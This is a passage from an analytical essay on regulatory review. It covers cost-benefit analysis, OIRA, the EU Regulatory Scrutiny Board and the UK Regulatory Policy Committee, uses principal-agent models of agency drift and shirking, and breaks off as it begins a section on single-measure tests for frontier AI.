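Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that the same kind of oversight can be good for one problem and bad for the other. Suppose first that the agency wants what the public wants but is lazy, and that the public loses nothing when officials work harder because the extra effort comes out of their spare time. In the example with two kinds of effort, suppose also that having no rule is worth 1.5 to both the public and the agency. Without oversight, the agency produces a rule of quality 4. A stricter overseer gets a better rule, up to a quality of about 5.4. If the overseer demands more than that, the agency proposes no rule and the public is left with 1.5. The public is therefore best off with an overseer who is more skeptical of new rules than the public itself, but not so skeptical that the agency stops proposing them.

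With drift, the agency works hard enough but likes the rule too much. Suppose the public, like the overseer, values having no rule at 5, and the agency's effort uses public money. Left alone, the agency produces a rule of quality 4 at a cost of 2, which leaves the public with 2. If the overseer insists on quality 5, the cost rises to 3.25 and the public gets only 1.75. The agency has then spent more public money on a rule that, even before subtracting its cost, is no better than having none. The overseer helps only if its demands make the agency give up on the rule, and the public could get the same result by banning it.

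This seems to contradict Posner, who thinks oversight through CBA is a good remedy for drift. The two models differ in what the overseer learns. In Posner's, the overseer learns from a reliable analysis how good each rule is, so it can approve the good ones and stop the rest. In the other, the overseer learns only how much visible work the agency did, and a veto can't turn a rule the public doesn't want into one it does. Which model fits better depends on whether outsiders can trust the numbers in a real CBA.

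### How often agencies study who gains and who loses

Distribution is a useful test of what happens when agencies must consider a dimension that the main total leaves out. Executive Order 12866 has directed agencies to consider distributive impacts since 1993. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank concerned with inequality, wrote in a 2023 letter to OIRA, *Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4, Regulatory Analysis*, that agencies rarely follow this instruction "in any meaningful way."

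The letter gives two examples of how the main total can hide a policy's effect on poorer people, even when that effect is the main issue. A federal rule that makes more workers eligible for overtime pay moves money from employers to employees, so the higher wages add nothing to the total in a standard CBA. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed restricting access to food stamps, and the analysis counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government. In both cases, an agency could skip studying the effect on poorer people without changing the total, and an overseer who looked only at the total wouldn't notice.

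Small businesses fare better in review than workers do. By law, agencies must consult an office of the Small Business Administration on most rules, to reduce the harm to small businesses and other small organizations. Workers have no equivalent office, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth thinks that reviewers often overlook them. If so, this fits the multitask model well, because the two groups raise similar questions about distribution, but only small businesses have a specialist overseer. The comparison is rough, though, because small businesses are also well organized and might get attention without the office.

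The think tank wants agencies to do more of this work, so it has a reason to stress how little they do now. Agencies may neglect distribution because OIRA can't judge the quality of a study of it, as the model predicts, or because OIRA has never insisted on one. If OIRA simply hasn't insisted, better experts there won't help much. The letter proposes an easy remedy, which is to make any agency that skips the study say so prominently, list the obstacles and give a timetable for overcoming them. This would work in either case, because OIRA can certainly tell whether a study exists, even if it can't tell a good one from a mediocre one.

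### How checkable real cost-benefit analyses are

Posner's argument works only if outsiders can follow the analysis. Cecot and Hahn, in *Transparency in Agency Cost–Benefit Analysis*, tested whether they can, using significant rules from October 2015 to September 2018. Of the 167 analyses that executive agencies produced, only 37 (22%) put a money value on at least some costs and some benefits. The share rises to around 30% if transfer rules are excluded. Two reviewers then scored those 37 analyses on a list of factual questions.

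| Question | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Did the agency publish a draft analysis by the time it proposed the rule? | 84% |
| Did the analysis name the office or outside firm that prepared it? | 68% |
| Did the summary explain how the analysis related to the decision? | 46% |
| Did the summary identify any of the data? | 42% |
| Did the summary identify any of the models? | 22% |

About three-quarters of the analyses discussed models somewhere in the text. None said which model mattered most, and fewer than half of those that named a model linked to any. Independent agencies did worse. The reviewers included 13 analyses from these agencies, under a looser standard, and none explained in its summary how the agency had used the analysis.

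These were the more complete analyses, so the average analysis is probably worse. The scores also measure whether an outsider could check the work, and a fully transparent analysis can still contain a bad estimate.

The highest-scoring analysis came from the Department of Energy, for a rule on the efficiency of commercial furnaces. The department posted its draft analysis two weeks before the proposed rule, along with the spreadsheets behind its models, so anyone could change an assumption and see how the results changed. The law behind the rule also required the department to determine whether the benefits exceeded the burdens.

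The Department of Justice's analysis of a rule on opioid addiction treatment was at the other end. The rule let more kinds of practitioners dispense the drugs used in treatment, and the department published the analysis a few days after the final rule. It explained in the rule, but not in the analysis, that the law required it to issue the rule whatever the analysis found, so any time someone spent finding a mistake in the analysis would have been wasted.

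When agencies do publish their models, outsiders can find serious mistakes. In 2018 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed to weaken emission standards for cars. Academics and the EPA's Science Advisory Board found errors in one of the models that could have changed whether the benefits exceeded the costs. The Atlantic reported that when the EPA's staff asked the highway agency for the code, they received a compiled program, which they could run but not fully examine. An agency can therefore keep even its partner on a joint rule from fully checking its calculations.

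Courts sometimes require this kind of openness. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule that let truck drivers drive for more hours. The agency had relied on a crash-risk model without letting the public comment on the method.

Full openness would be expensive. Congress has considered bills that would stop the EPA from relying on studies whose data are not public. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that one such bill would cost the agency $250 million a year, while another estimate of the cost of opening up the data was $46 million. Such a bill could also stop the EPA from using the Six Cities study, an important source of evidence that fine particles kill people, because its researchers had promised to keep participants' medical records confidential. Cecot and Hahn recommend that agencies publish their models and main inputs but not, for now, all the raw data behind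 every study. That seems sensible, because posting a spreadsheet costs almost nothing and lets outsiders test the assumptions that matter most.

### When the total hides the choices

Some critics think cost-benefit analysis makes decisions less transparent. Amy Sinden wrote in 2004 that its danger lies in "its false promise of determinacy, its pretense of objectivity and scientific accuracy", which she thinks leaves it open to manipulation. The analyses can also be so long and technical that a reader would learn more from a plain explanation.

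Sunstein's air rule shows how the manipulation might work. Its benefits are $1.35 billion, of which $1 billion comes from preventing 100 deaths. Suppose an agency that dislikes the rule assumes that particles do no harm below a certain concentration, so that the rule prevents only 40 deaths. If the agency leaves the figure for illnesses unchanged, the benefits fall to $750 million, and a net benefit of $450 million becomes a net cost of $150 million. OIRA's staff could check the arithmetic and find no mistake, because the whole difference comes from the assumption about the concentration at which particles become harmful.

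The EPA did something similar in 2019, when it replaced President Obama's rule on power plant emissions with a weaker one. It counted only the domestic benefits of cutting carbon dioxide, whereas earlier analyses had counted global benefits. It also added a supplementary analysis with a threshold for particles, which greatly reduced the estimated value of cleaner air. Several scholars criticized the method. Cecot and Hahn point out that these critics could do so only because the EPA had prepared and published its analysis.

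Sinden's objection shows that the multitask problem also exists inside a CBA. Overseers can see the arithmetic, but much of the judgment about models and evidence is hidden, so demanding more detailed totals may produce more arithmetic and less thought about whether the assumptions are right. Still, a reader who distrusts the threshold can change it and recalculate. If an official had written only that the health benefits were "moderate", nobody could tell whether that judgment depended on a threshold. A CBA is easier to check than a general judgment, but only for someone who has the model and the expertise to run it, and a busy member of Congress usually has neither.

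Officials may also want to hide the choices because they expect the public to dislike any comparison of lives with money. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, tested this in an online survey of 1,004 people, showing some a policy with a numerical cost-benefit argument and others the same policy without one. The argument did not reduce support and may have increased it. This is only one survey of paid online respondents, but it suggests that officials have little reason to leave the numbers out for fear of the public's reaction.

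### Why agencies shade their reports

An agency that can't lie outright can still be vague. Chen studies this with the "cheap talk" model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In the model, one side knows the facts, the other makes the decision, and nothing stops the informed side from exaggerating.

Suppose the right strictness for a rule is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Only the agency knows this number. The White House wants the rule set at the right number, but the agency always wants it 10 points stricter. If the White House took the agency's reports literally, the agency would add 10 to each one. The White House would expect this and subtract 10, so the agency would then have to add 20 to get the rule it wants.

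The agency can still credibly report whether the right number is below or above 30, but nothing more precise. The White House then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 15 if the agency reports "below" and 65 if it reports "above". If the number is exactly 30, the agency wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 when the number is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

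If the agency wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly report one of three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 or more, its reports would carry no information. The reports get vaguer as the difference between what the two sides want grows, even though the agency always knows the exact number.

Chen adds an option for OIRA to investigate at a cost. Depending on that cost, OIRA may review all reports, some, or none. As in the basic model, the reports become less informative as the political distance between the agency and the White House grows. But when OIRA reviews selectively, they also become less informative as OIRA gets better at finding the facts. The agency, like the White House, wants the rule to fit actual conditions, so it sometimes has a reason to invite a review, and this limits what it can credibly say without one. The White House may still end up better informed,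 because it learns from OIRA as well as from the report. Judging OIRA only by the precision of agencies' reports could therefore understate its value.

An agency is also more precise with the White House if a moderate third party is listening and can influence how strict the final rule is. If the third party has extreme views, even an agency that agrees completely with the White House will be vague, because the third party could use precise information to push the rule too far. Publishing an analysis may therefore make officials more guarded about what they write down, though it also lets outsiders catch mistakes, as with the car standards.

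Requiring an agency to put everything in dollars doesn't remove this problem if the agency picks the inputs. If nobody can check the figure, the White House should treat "the benefits are $1.35 billion" with about the same caution as "the benefits are large", even though it sounds more precise. The advantage that Posner claims for CBA comes from checking the figures, and stating them in dollars adds very little without that.

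### Why agencies fail to gather the facts

In cheap-talk models, the agency already knows the facts. In practice somebody has to collect them, and Stephenson points out in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that officials' gain from doing so may be very different from the public's. Suppose a study would cost an agency $1 million in staff time and save the public $5 million on average by preventing a bad rule. If the agency would gain only $600,000 from being better informed, it won't do the study.

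One way to get the agency to do the study is to give it more freedom to act on the results. If officials can use them to pursue a policy they care about, the study may become worth $1.5 million to them, and they will do it. They will also sometimes use that freedom to follow their own preferences. If this drift costs the public $2 million on average, the public still gains $2 million after paying for the study. Stephenson describes this kind of trade-off between making good use of information and getting somebody to collect it. Similarly, Ryan Bubb and Patrick Warren have modeled a president who appoints zealous officials because they shirk less.

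This gives multidimensional review an advantage that the multitask model leaves out. If the review prevents an agency from acting on fairness or dignity, its staff have little reason to study how a regulation would affect either, and the overseer will never see that information. Letting the agency weigh those effects gives the staff a reason to study them. It also lets them slant their findings, so the extra freedom is safest where someone else can check the results.

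## What central review offices do about error and shirking

An agency with discretion to judge several kinds of impact will sometimes study the impacts badly or slant its findings, so someone outside the agency has to check its work. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, a central review office does this.

### What happens to a draft

A central review office sets a common method, such as Circular A-4, before it receives any draft rules. Fixing choices such as the discount rate in advance lowers agency cost and saves time, but a bad method produces the same mistake in every analysis that uses it. If the official rate is too high, every rule with distant benefits looks worse than it is, and error cost rises.

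The office's staff check the calculation in a draft and ask about missing alternatives. This catches some honest mistakes, but it probably does more to reduce shirking, because an agency that expects a careful reader has more reason to do the work properly.

OIRA also asks other departments for objections. The EPA may not know that its air rule would close a power plant the electricity grid depends on, but the Department of Energy probably does. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, argue that agencies devoted to one mission are prone to "tunnel vision" and have little reason to look after another agency's interests. Both worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006 and say they may be biased. Other departments also have their own missions, so their objections can replace one agency's drift with another's.

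Finally, the office can send the draft back. This works mainly as a threat, and it is the step most likely to cause a long delay.

| Step | Cost it mainly lowers | Cost it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a common method | Agency cost, and some decision cost | Error cost, where the method fits badly |
| Checking the analysis | Agency cost, and some error cost | Decision cost |
| Gathering objections | Error cost, and drift by the agency | Decision cost, and drift by other departments |
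| Sending the draft back | Agency cost | Decision cost, mostly through delay |

Delaying a good rule can be expensive. Sunstein's air rule has net benefits of $450 million a year, so a 90-day review that delays it for the full period costs about $111 million. If the rule then runs for ten years, the review has to improve it by about $11 million a year, or 2.5% of its net benefits, to make up for the delay (ignoring discounting). That is a modest improvement for a flawed draft, but if the review changes nothing, its only benefit is any extra care the agency took because it expected to be reviewed.

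### OIRA, the EU board and the UK committee

The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board and Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) do similar work to OIRA, with very different powers.

| | OIRA | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Regulatory Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of the White House budget office | Inside the European Commission, but separate from the departments that draft laws | An independent committee that advises the government |
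| Staff | Career officials under a head whom the president chooses | A chair, four senior Commission officials and four outside experts | Economists and generalists from business and universities |
| What it judges | The analysis, and whether the rule fits the president's policies | The analysis only | The analysis only |
| After a bad verdict | The agency revises the draft, or the president settles the dispute | The department revises it; after a second bad verdict, only the commissioners can let it proceed | Ministers can go ahead anyway |

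The board replaced an earlier body in 2015. Its nine members work for it full-time for three years and can't be reappointed, according to Vaping Post's *أوروبا* (2026), an Arabic-language account of a dispute over tobacco. They therefore have no reason to please anyone to get a second term, although the four officials among them presumably expect to keep working for the Commission. The board's opinions are positive, positive with reservations, or negative.

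A negative opinion can delay a proposal. On November 9, 2026, the board rejected the impact assessment for new EU tobacco rules, and the proposal will probably slip into 2027. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Commission Watchdog Rejects Tobacco Impact Assessment* (2026) lists reported complaints about whether the measures were proportionate and about missing analysis of their tax and social effects. The Commission publishes the board's opinion only after adopting the proposal, so until then the public has to rely on such reports.

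The commissioners can overrule the board. The board gave negative opinions in May and November 2021 on a draft law about companies' responsibility for their suppliers, but the Commission proposed the law in February 2022, about a year late. Vaping Post adds that the board can't stop the Commission from publishing an evaluation of an existing law. The board gave the evaluation of the current tobacco rules a negative opinion in December 2025, and the Commission published the evaluation the following April.

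The British committee (RPC) appoints its members through open competition and describes itself as an independent watchdog. It has less power than the other two offices, but a new framework has moved its scrutiny to an earlier stage, when officials are still deciding whether to regulate and which options to consider (RPC 2025). Of the 77 submissions it received in 2024–25, 27 came under the new framework and 43 were impact assessments under the old one. Early review makes it easier to change course, because officials have not yet spent long defending a draft. But there is less analysis to check at that stage, and an agency can still do the later work badly.

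A review office needs some power to deter shirking, because an agency can ignore criticism that has no consequences. Independence matters more when the government's leaders push an agency away from the aims the legislature gave it. OIRA is poorly placed to object if a president does this, because part of its job is to see that rules fit the president's policies.

### Zealous agencies and moderate reviewers

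In January 2010 the EPA proposed a much tighter limit on ozone. In September 2011 OIRA stopped it, and Sunstein wrote to the head of the EPA that President Obama did not support finishing the rule at that time. Obama had appointed both of them, a self-described environmentalist to head the EPA and a supporter of CBA to head OIRA. Bubb and Warren (2012), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, offer a reason a president might set up such a conflict on purpose.

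In their model, the agency first has to find something worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant. Searching takes effort, and the president can't easily reward it. If the agency finds an opportunity, somebody sets the strictness of the rule, s. The rule's value to a person who gives its benefits a weight of k is

value = kBs − s²/2

where B is the benefit of each unit of strictness and s²/2 is the cost. That person's ideal strictness is kB. Let the president's weight be 1. A mission-driven agency has a higher weight, so it wants stricter rules, but it also gains more from each rule and searches harder.

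The figures in the table are invented. B is 10, and the agency's chance of finding an opportunity equals the rule's value to the agency divided by 200.

| Agency's weight | Who sets the strictness | Chance of a find | Strictness | Value of a rule to the president | Average value per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency | 25% | 10 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | The agency | 56% | 15 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
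| 1.5 | A reviewer with weight 1 | 50% | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | The agency | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A reviewer with weight 1 | 75% | 10 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 2 | A reviewer with weight 1.2 | 84% | 12 | 48 | 40.3 |

An agency that agrees with the president sets the right strictness but doesn't look very hard for rules to make. Without a reviewer, the president does best with an agency whose weight is 1.5, which makes rules somewhat too strict but finds more of them. A zealot with a weight of 2 is worthless to the president without a reviewer, because its rules are so strict that the president sees their costs as canceling their benefits. With a reviewer, the same zealot is the best choice in the table. The zealot and the reviewer therefore complement each other, whereas older theories treated loyal appointees and central review as substitutes.

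The best reviewer in the model favors slightly more regulation than the president does. An agency that expects the White House to weaken all its rules has less reason to look for opportunities to regulate, so it is worth conceding a little to the agency. In practice, OIRA can block a draft or send it back but doesn't normally write the rule, and Bubb and Warren show that a reviewer with only a veto leads to much the same result.

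Bubb and Warren illustrate their model with the early EPA. President Nixon's advisers feared that a department responsible for both pollution and natural resources would protect the environment less vigorously, so in 1970 he created an agency with one mission. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, soon pursued polluters more aggressively than the White House liked. In May 1971 the budget director began requiring the EPA to clear its rules before issuing them, and the air quality guidelines that came out of this review included an instruction for states to consider economic effects. The case fits the model, but Bubb and Warren chose it as an illustration and do not claim to have tested the theory. A president may also appoint zealots simply to reward supporters.

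When a president mainly wants to loosen old rules, the president does better, for the same reason, with an agency head who is even more hostile to regulation. If the parties alternate in power, policy then swings further in each direction than either president would ideally want. Good central review reduces the swings in the rules, but it makes the people who run the agencies more extreme.

### When the agency hides what it knows

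The reviewer can correct an agency's bias only if it knows how much good the rule would do. Suppose the benefit, B, is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and the reviewer shares the president's views. The agency sometimes learns the true figure and can then either prove it or keep quiet. If the agency keeps quiet, a reviewer who thinks it doesn't know the figure will assume the average and set a strictness of 10.

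If B is really 8, an honest report leads to a strictness of 8. An agency with a weight of 1.1 wants 8.8, which is closer to 8 than to 10, so it reports the truth. An agency with a weight of 1.5 wants 12, so it keeps quiet. In this example, any agency with a weight above 1.125 hides the bad news, including every useful zealot in the table.

The reviewer will eventually learn that a silent agency may be hiding what it knows. If the agency knows the true figure four times out of five and hides it whenever it is 8, the benefit averages about 8.7 when the agency is silent. The reviewer then sets a strictness of 8.7 in all those cases, which is too strict when the agency is hiding an 8 and too lax when it doesn't know the figure.

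In this example, the president loses only about 0.5% of a rule's value when the agency hides facts, which is small compared with the benefit of an agency that works much harder. If B could be either 4 or 16, the loss would be nearly 4%. When the hidden facts matter enough, the president does better to appoint an agency whose preferences are close enough to the reviewer's that it will tell the truth, even though it will work less hard. Bubb and Warren expect this mainly in highly technical fields where few rival interest groups can supply the missing information. Public comments and a compulsory CBA reduce the problem because both make facts harder to hide.

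The model also makes a generous assumption about agencies, which is that they can stay silent but can't mislead. The EPA's choice of a particle threshold in 2019 shows that an agency can answer every question and still steer the result. A reviewer needs its own source of information to deal with that, and needs it more when there are more dimensions on which an agency can be selective.

### Whether review improves the analysis

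Researchers have tried to measure OIRA's effect with the Regulatory Report Card, which scores impact analyses on their quality and use. McLaughlin and Ellig (2011) used scores for rules from 2008, the last full year of the Bush administration, and found weaker analysis in the rules that the administration hurried out near the end of its term. Both OIRA and the agencies have less time during such a rush, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. Ellig and Fike (2016) compared the scores with the way each rule was made. Their results suggest that giving OIRA a larger role and more resources would improve the analyses, as would earlier public notice of planned rules.

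These are correlations, and OIRA may spend more time on rules that already have a serious analysis. A better test would use a sudden change in which rules get reviewed, such as in 2018, when OIRA began to review most tax rules. Dooling and Hickman have applied the same scorecard to tax rules in *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations*. Equitable Growth's early assessment, *A framework for economic analysis of tax regulations* (2018), found that review had delayed guidance and used more resources, with little evidence of better rules. But that was within a year of the change, when both sides were still learning.

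GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed 28 tax rules with effects of $100 million or more. It found that the Treasury and the IRS consistently compared alternative designs, which in some cases led them to make new tax benefits easier to claim. They were less consistent about estimating costs, benefits and revenue. The audit doesn't separate OIRA's influence from the Treasury's usual practice.

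The European board's record is also hard to interpret, because an increase in negative opinions could mean worse drafts or stricter reviewers. In 2023 the board examined 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* describes the quality of the assessments as broadly unchanged and reports more negative opinions on evaluations. The figures from Sweden's review council are ambiguous in the same way. It found only 41% of impact assessments acceptable in 2025, compared with around 60% in recent years, according to Regelrådet's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026). The share should have been rising if regular review steadily taught ministries to do better.

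The board rejected the draft assessment for the AI Act in December 2020 and passed a revised version, with reservations, in March 2021. The rejection made the department do more work than it had planned, but the revised version still had uneven coverage and double counting, the faults most typical of multidimensional review.

Overall, there is reasonable evidence that review makes agencies produce more analysis, and much weaker evidence that the rules are better as a result.

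### Complaints about central review

Critics say that central review is biased against regulation. OIRA reads the rules that agencies propose, so it can stop a harmful rule (a false alarm) but has much less opportunity to notice a good one that nobody wrote (a miss). Graham and Noe reply that CBA itself favors neither more regulation nor less. That is true of the method, but the complaint is about which decisions the office sees. Bubb and Warren answer it better by arguing that a president with a reliable reviewer can risk appointing more energetic regulators. An office could also ask agencies about neglected problems, though this would add to its workload.

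Critics also complain that presidents use review for politics. The president's wishes decided the ozone rule, for example. Supporters see this as an advantage because voters chose the president, and Graham and Noe count responsiveness to presidential priorities among OIRA's benefits. But OIRA judges the analysis and the politics together, so outsiders often can't tell which of them held up a rule. The EU's arrangement is better here because its board judges only the analysis, and commissioners who overrule the board have to take responsibility for doing so.

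Delay is a real drawback of central review, but reading the assessment often accounts for only a small part of it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* records that the board received the draft assessment for the act, a telecoms law, on November 26, 2025, and discussed it three weeks later. Most of the delay comes from redoing work, which counts against the office only if the work didn't need redoing.

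Agencies can also avoid review. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* (Livermore 2014) cites research on agencies doing this through their choice of a rule's form or how much analysis accompanies it. For example, an agency might split a rule with effects of $180 million into two of $90 million, each below the $100 million threshold, or issue informal guidance instead of a rule. When agencies avoid review this way, central review raises decision cost without lowering agency cost. OIRA can call in a smaller rule that raises novel issues, but only if it knows about the rule.

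Livermore shows that the agencies, above all the EPA, wrote much of the CBA method, although most scholars on both sides of the debate share Posner's view of CBA as the White House's tool for controlling agencies. The EPA has far more economists than OIRA, pays for outside research, and worked hard on its estimate of the value of a statistical life. Estimates of the benefits of rules that rely on this value can vary tenfold, so whoever settles the number has a great deal of influence. Using its preferred figures, the EPA could defend benefits of more than $1 trillion a year from its air rules.

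Once a method becomes standard, it also constrains the reviewer. An agency that follows it has what Livermore calls a safe harbor, because OIRA can't easily object to a calculation that uses the accepted figures. This weakens Posner's case, since an overseer learns less from a check that the agency helped to design. The case still has some force, though, because a figure that the EPA defended years ago in front of other economists is harder to adjust to suit one rule than a figure it makes up today. The agency's influence over the method mostly leads to a consistent bias, which a reviewer can look for, rather than a different distortion in each rule.

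The safe harbor protects an agency only if the agency wants to use it. In January 2026, the EPA's leaders decided to stop putting a dollar value on health benefits, which meant abandoning figures that the agency's economists had defended for decades.

### OIRA takes in the independent agencies

President Trump's order of February 2025 greatly increased the number and variety of agencies under OIRA review by adding independent agencies. Graham and Noe note that a section of the American Bar Association has recommended this since at least 1990, and the idea has long had support from both parties. There was a good case for it on quality alone, because independent agencies had done worse than executive ones in Cecot and Hahn's study of transparency.

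In 2026, for example, a federal court in Texas struck down a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers. The court found that the FTC had exceeded its authority, had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, and had not considered less burdensome alternatives. The FTC issued the rule before OIRA reviewed the agency's work, and reviewers tend to notice when an agency has not considered alternatives. Graham and Noe expect courts to demand this kind of reasoning more often, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

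The order gained much more force on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* overturned a 1935 precedent on the removal of agency heads. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor, Restores President’s Power to Remove Officers* (2026), a press release from a group that had argued for this result, welcomes the ruling as a way to make agencies answer to voters through the president. On the same day, the court ruled 5 to 4 against the president's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.

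The effect on drift depends on whose aims the agency is supposed to follow. An FTC that ignored the president may have been faithful to Congress, which designed it to be independent. If so, bringing it under OIRA reduces drift from the president's aims but may increase drift from the statute's. Bubb and Warren's model predicts more extreme appointees at agencies with central review than at those without it, so presidents may now choose more zealous heads for the formerly independent agencies.

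### The EU changes AI law without a full assessment

The EU has moved the other way and let some proposals bypass its review office. The European Ombudsman points out that an agreement between EU institutions requires the Commission to assess initiatives it expects to have "significant economic, environmental or social impacts". In 2025 the Commission presented ten "omnibus" packages, each amending many laws at once to cut paperwork. Yet RegWatchEurope, a network of national review bodies, studied the first six, which covered more than 50 laws, and found that none came with an impact assessment.

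The seventh package contained the Commission's proposals to simplify the AI Act and postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The changes did not need a positive opinion from the board, which the original act had obtained only on its second attempt. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the aim as reducing administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights and innovation. The AI part is already in force, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026).

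The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three other sets of proposals that the European Commission had called urgent, including the first omnibus. She found maladministration, partly because the Commission had not properly explained the urgency or recorded why it departed from its own rules. The Commission replied that its staff documents set out the evidence, but it published some of them only after the proposals, too late to influence the choice. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, the Commission has since accepted that it should record and explain such exceptions.

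On April 28, 2026, the Commission's president decided that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinions on omnibus packages would carry no rating. The first effects were visible within weeks. The board says in *Impact assessment / Omnibus to simplify energy product legislation* (2026) that the draft neither clearly distinguishes its two options nor adequately assesses the social impact. Such faults could have led to a negative opinion on an ordinary proposal. Here the board concluded only that officials "should" revise the report, whereas it had written "must" for the Digital Networks Act.

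An unrated opinion is still better than the lack of any scrutiny in 2025, since the department has to prepare an assessment and hear what is wrong with it. But removing the rating also removes the threat that deters shirking. The change also shows how fragile the board's independence is. Its members can't be reappointed or told what to write, yet one decision by the president of the Commission took away their power over a class of proposals. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, complains that the wider reforms announced that day did nothing to strengthen the board's independence.

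These proposals reduced regulation, so they raise the opposite of the usual complaint about review. A government that wants fewer rules can exempt its deregulation from the scrutiny it applies to new rules. Removing a safeguard without studying it can be as serious a mistake as adding a useless one.

### The dispute over tax rules

American tax rules were exempt from OIRA's review for most of the past forty years. The first Trump administration ended the exemption in 2018, an agreement of June 2023 restored it, and the second Trump administration ended it again. Supporters of review argue, for example in Law & Liberty's *Expanding Cost-Benefit Analysis Helps Tame the Administrative State*, that tax rules can greatly affect growth and that the Treasury is as likely as any other agency to have tunnel vision.

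*Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026), a proposal published in October, would restore the exemption and extend it to rules on Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, health insurance marketplaces and food stamps. Transfer rules like these made up roughly half of the rules OIRA reviewed from 2002 to 2023. A standard CBA leaves the transfers out of the total and counts only the paperwork, so almost any rule that collects more tax fails.

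Leiserson's main example is large partnerships that avoided tax by shifting the recorded cost of assets between related companies. In 2024 the Treasury announced several measures against this, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. The Trump administration later moved to repeal one of them, a reporting requirement. Its analysis found that the repeal would save businesses $163 million in compliance costs and have no other material economic effect.

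The comparison with $100 billion somewhat overstates the point, because that figure covers all the measures, not just the one repealed. Mondaq's *Treasury Course Corrects, Pulling Two Heavily Criticized Reg Packages* adds that the government still intends to challenge such transactions in company audits, so it may collect part of the money. But Leiserson is right that an analysis of a tax rule is of little use if it leaves out the effect on tax revenue.

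One alternative is to correct the calculation. Daniel Hemel, Jennifer Nou and David Weisbach proposed a "marginal revenue rule", which *Putting the Public Benefit in Cost Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations* summarizes. This counts revenue as a benefit only when it comes from a change in people's behavior. Suppose a regulation raises $100 million, of which $30 million comes from companies that abandon a tax shelter, and compliance costs $10 million. A standard CBA shows a loss of $10 million, while the marginal revenue rule shows a gain of $20 million. That is an improvement, but it still omits who pays the tax, which is often the reason for the regulation.

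Leiserson would go further and remove OIRA's power to approve these rules. Agencies would still publish an analysis but would decide what to include. The two proposals are separable. The argument against using CBA for transfers is strong, and Adler and Posner accept a version of it. The argument against an outside check is weaker, because an agency that chooses its own analysis and approves its own work can shirk more easily. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes a November article in which Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant agree that economic analysis can help officials judge whether a rule's compliance costs are worthwhile. Someone should then check that the analysis does this, and the practical difficulty is finding a reviewer who understands taxes.

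### Whether such an office can check several dimensions

OIRA's experience with tax suggests what happens when an office built for one kind of analysis takes on another. Before the 2018 change, Brookings' *How OIRA and Treasury can work together to improve tax regulation* warned that OIRA had few tax experts and that its usual approach to cost-benefit analysis would not work for tax rules. OIRA would face both problems again if it had to assess discrimination, privacy or harm to wildlife.

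A generalist can still tell whether an agency compared real alternatives, used the same baseline throughout, and wrote anything about the people who would lose. The European board already does this. It told the officials behind the Digital Networks Act to analyze all four problems in a uniform way, and those behind the energy labels to study whether shoppers would understand them. The board can see that a study of social effects is missing or thin, but judging whether the study is right takes knowledge of the subject, and the board's nine members can't know every subject.

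To deal with error and shirking properly, an office would need its own specialists in each dimension it enforces. Borrowing them from other departments is cheaper, and OIRA in effect does this through its rounds of objections, but those departments have their own interests to defend. The specialists would also have to stay long enough to remember what agencies promised last time. Graham and Noe value OIRA's career staff for this reason. The European board's single three-year terms sacrifice some of that memory for independence.

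The office would also need a written standard for each dimension, comparable to Circular A-4. Each standard should specify the unit, the baseline, the range of outcomes and what an agency must do when it has no data. An agency could report distribution as a table of gains and losses by income group, and discrimination as the expected number of people wrongly refused a job or a loan. The Commission is working on a "matrix of key impacts" that might become such a standard. EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), a statement by a network of environmental groups, complains that the Commission has not explained what the matrix would mean in practice.

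Livermore's finding suggests that the agency with the most experts will probably have the most influence over these standards, and for a new dimension only one agency may have any experts. An office should therefore pay for some outside research before it adopts a measure, and keep the measure fixed afterward. It should also be able to return a draft for failing on any dimension it enforces. Otherwise agencies will learn that only the money figures matter and put their effort into those.

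All this would cost more, but possibly not much compared with what is at stake. In the earlier invented comparison, the office cost $5 million per decision and left $20 million of agency cost under multidimensional review. Doubling its budget to hire specialists would be worthwhile if they reduced that $20 million to less than $15 million. They are most likely to do so on dimensions where experts broadly agree on how to measure the harm. Where experts disagree, hiring more of them mostly leads to better-informed disagreement. The office would do better to ask only for a clear description and leave the judgment to someone who answers to voters.

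## Single-measure tests for frontier AI

Recruiting specialists in each kind of harm takes years, while developers release new frontier models several times a year. A government can save time by judging a model, or a rule about models, by a single number. There are three main ways to do this.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
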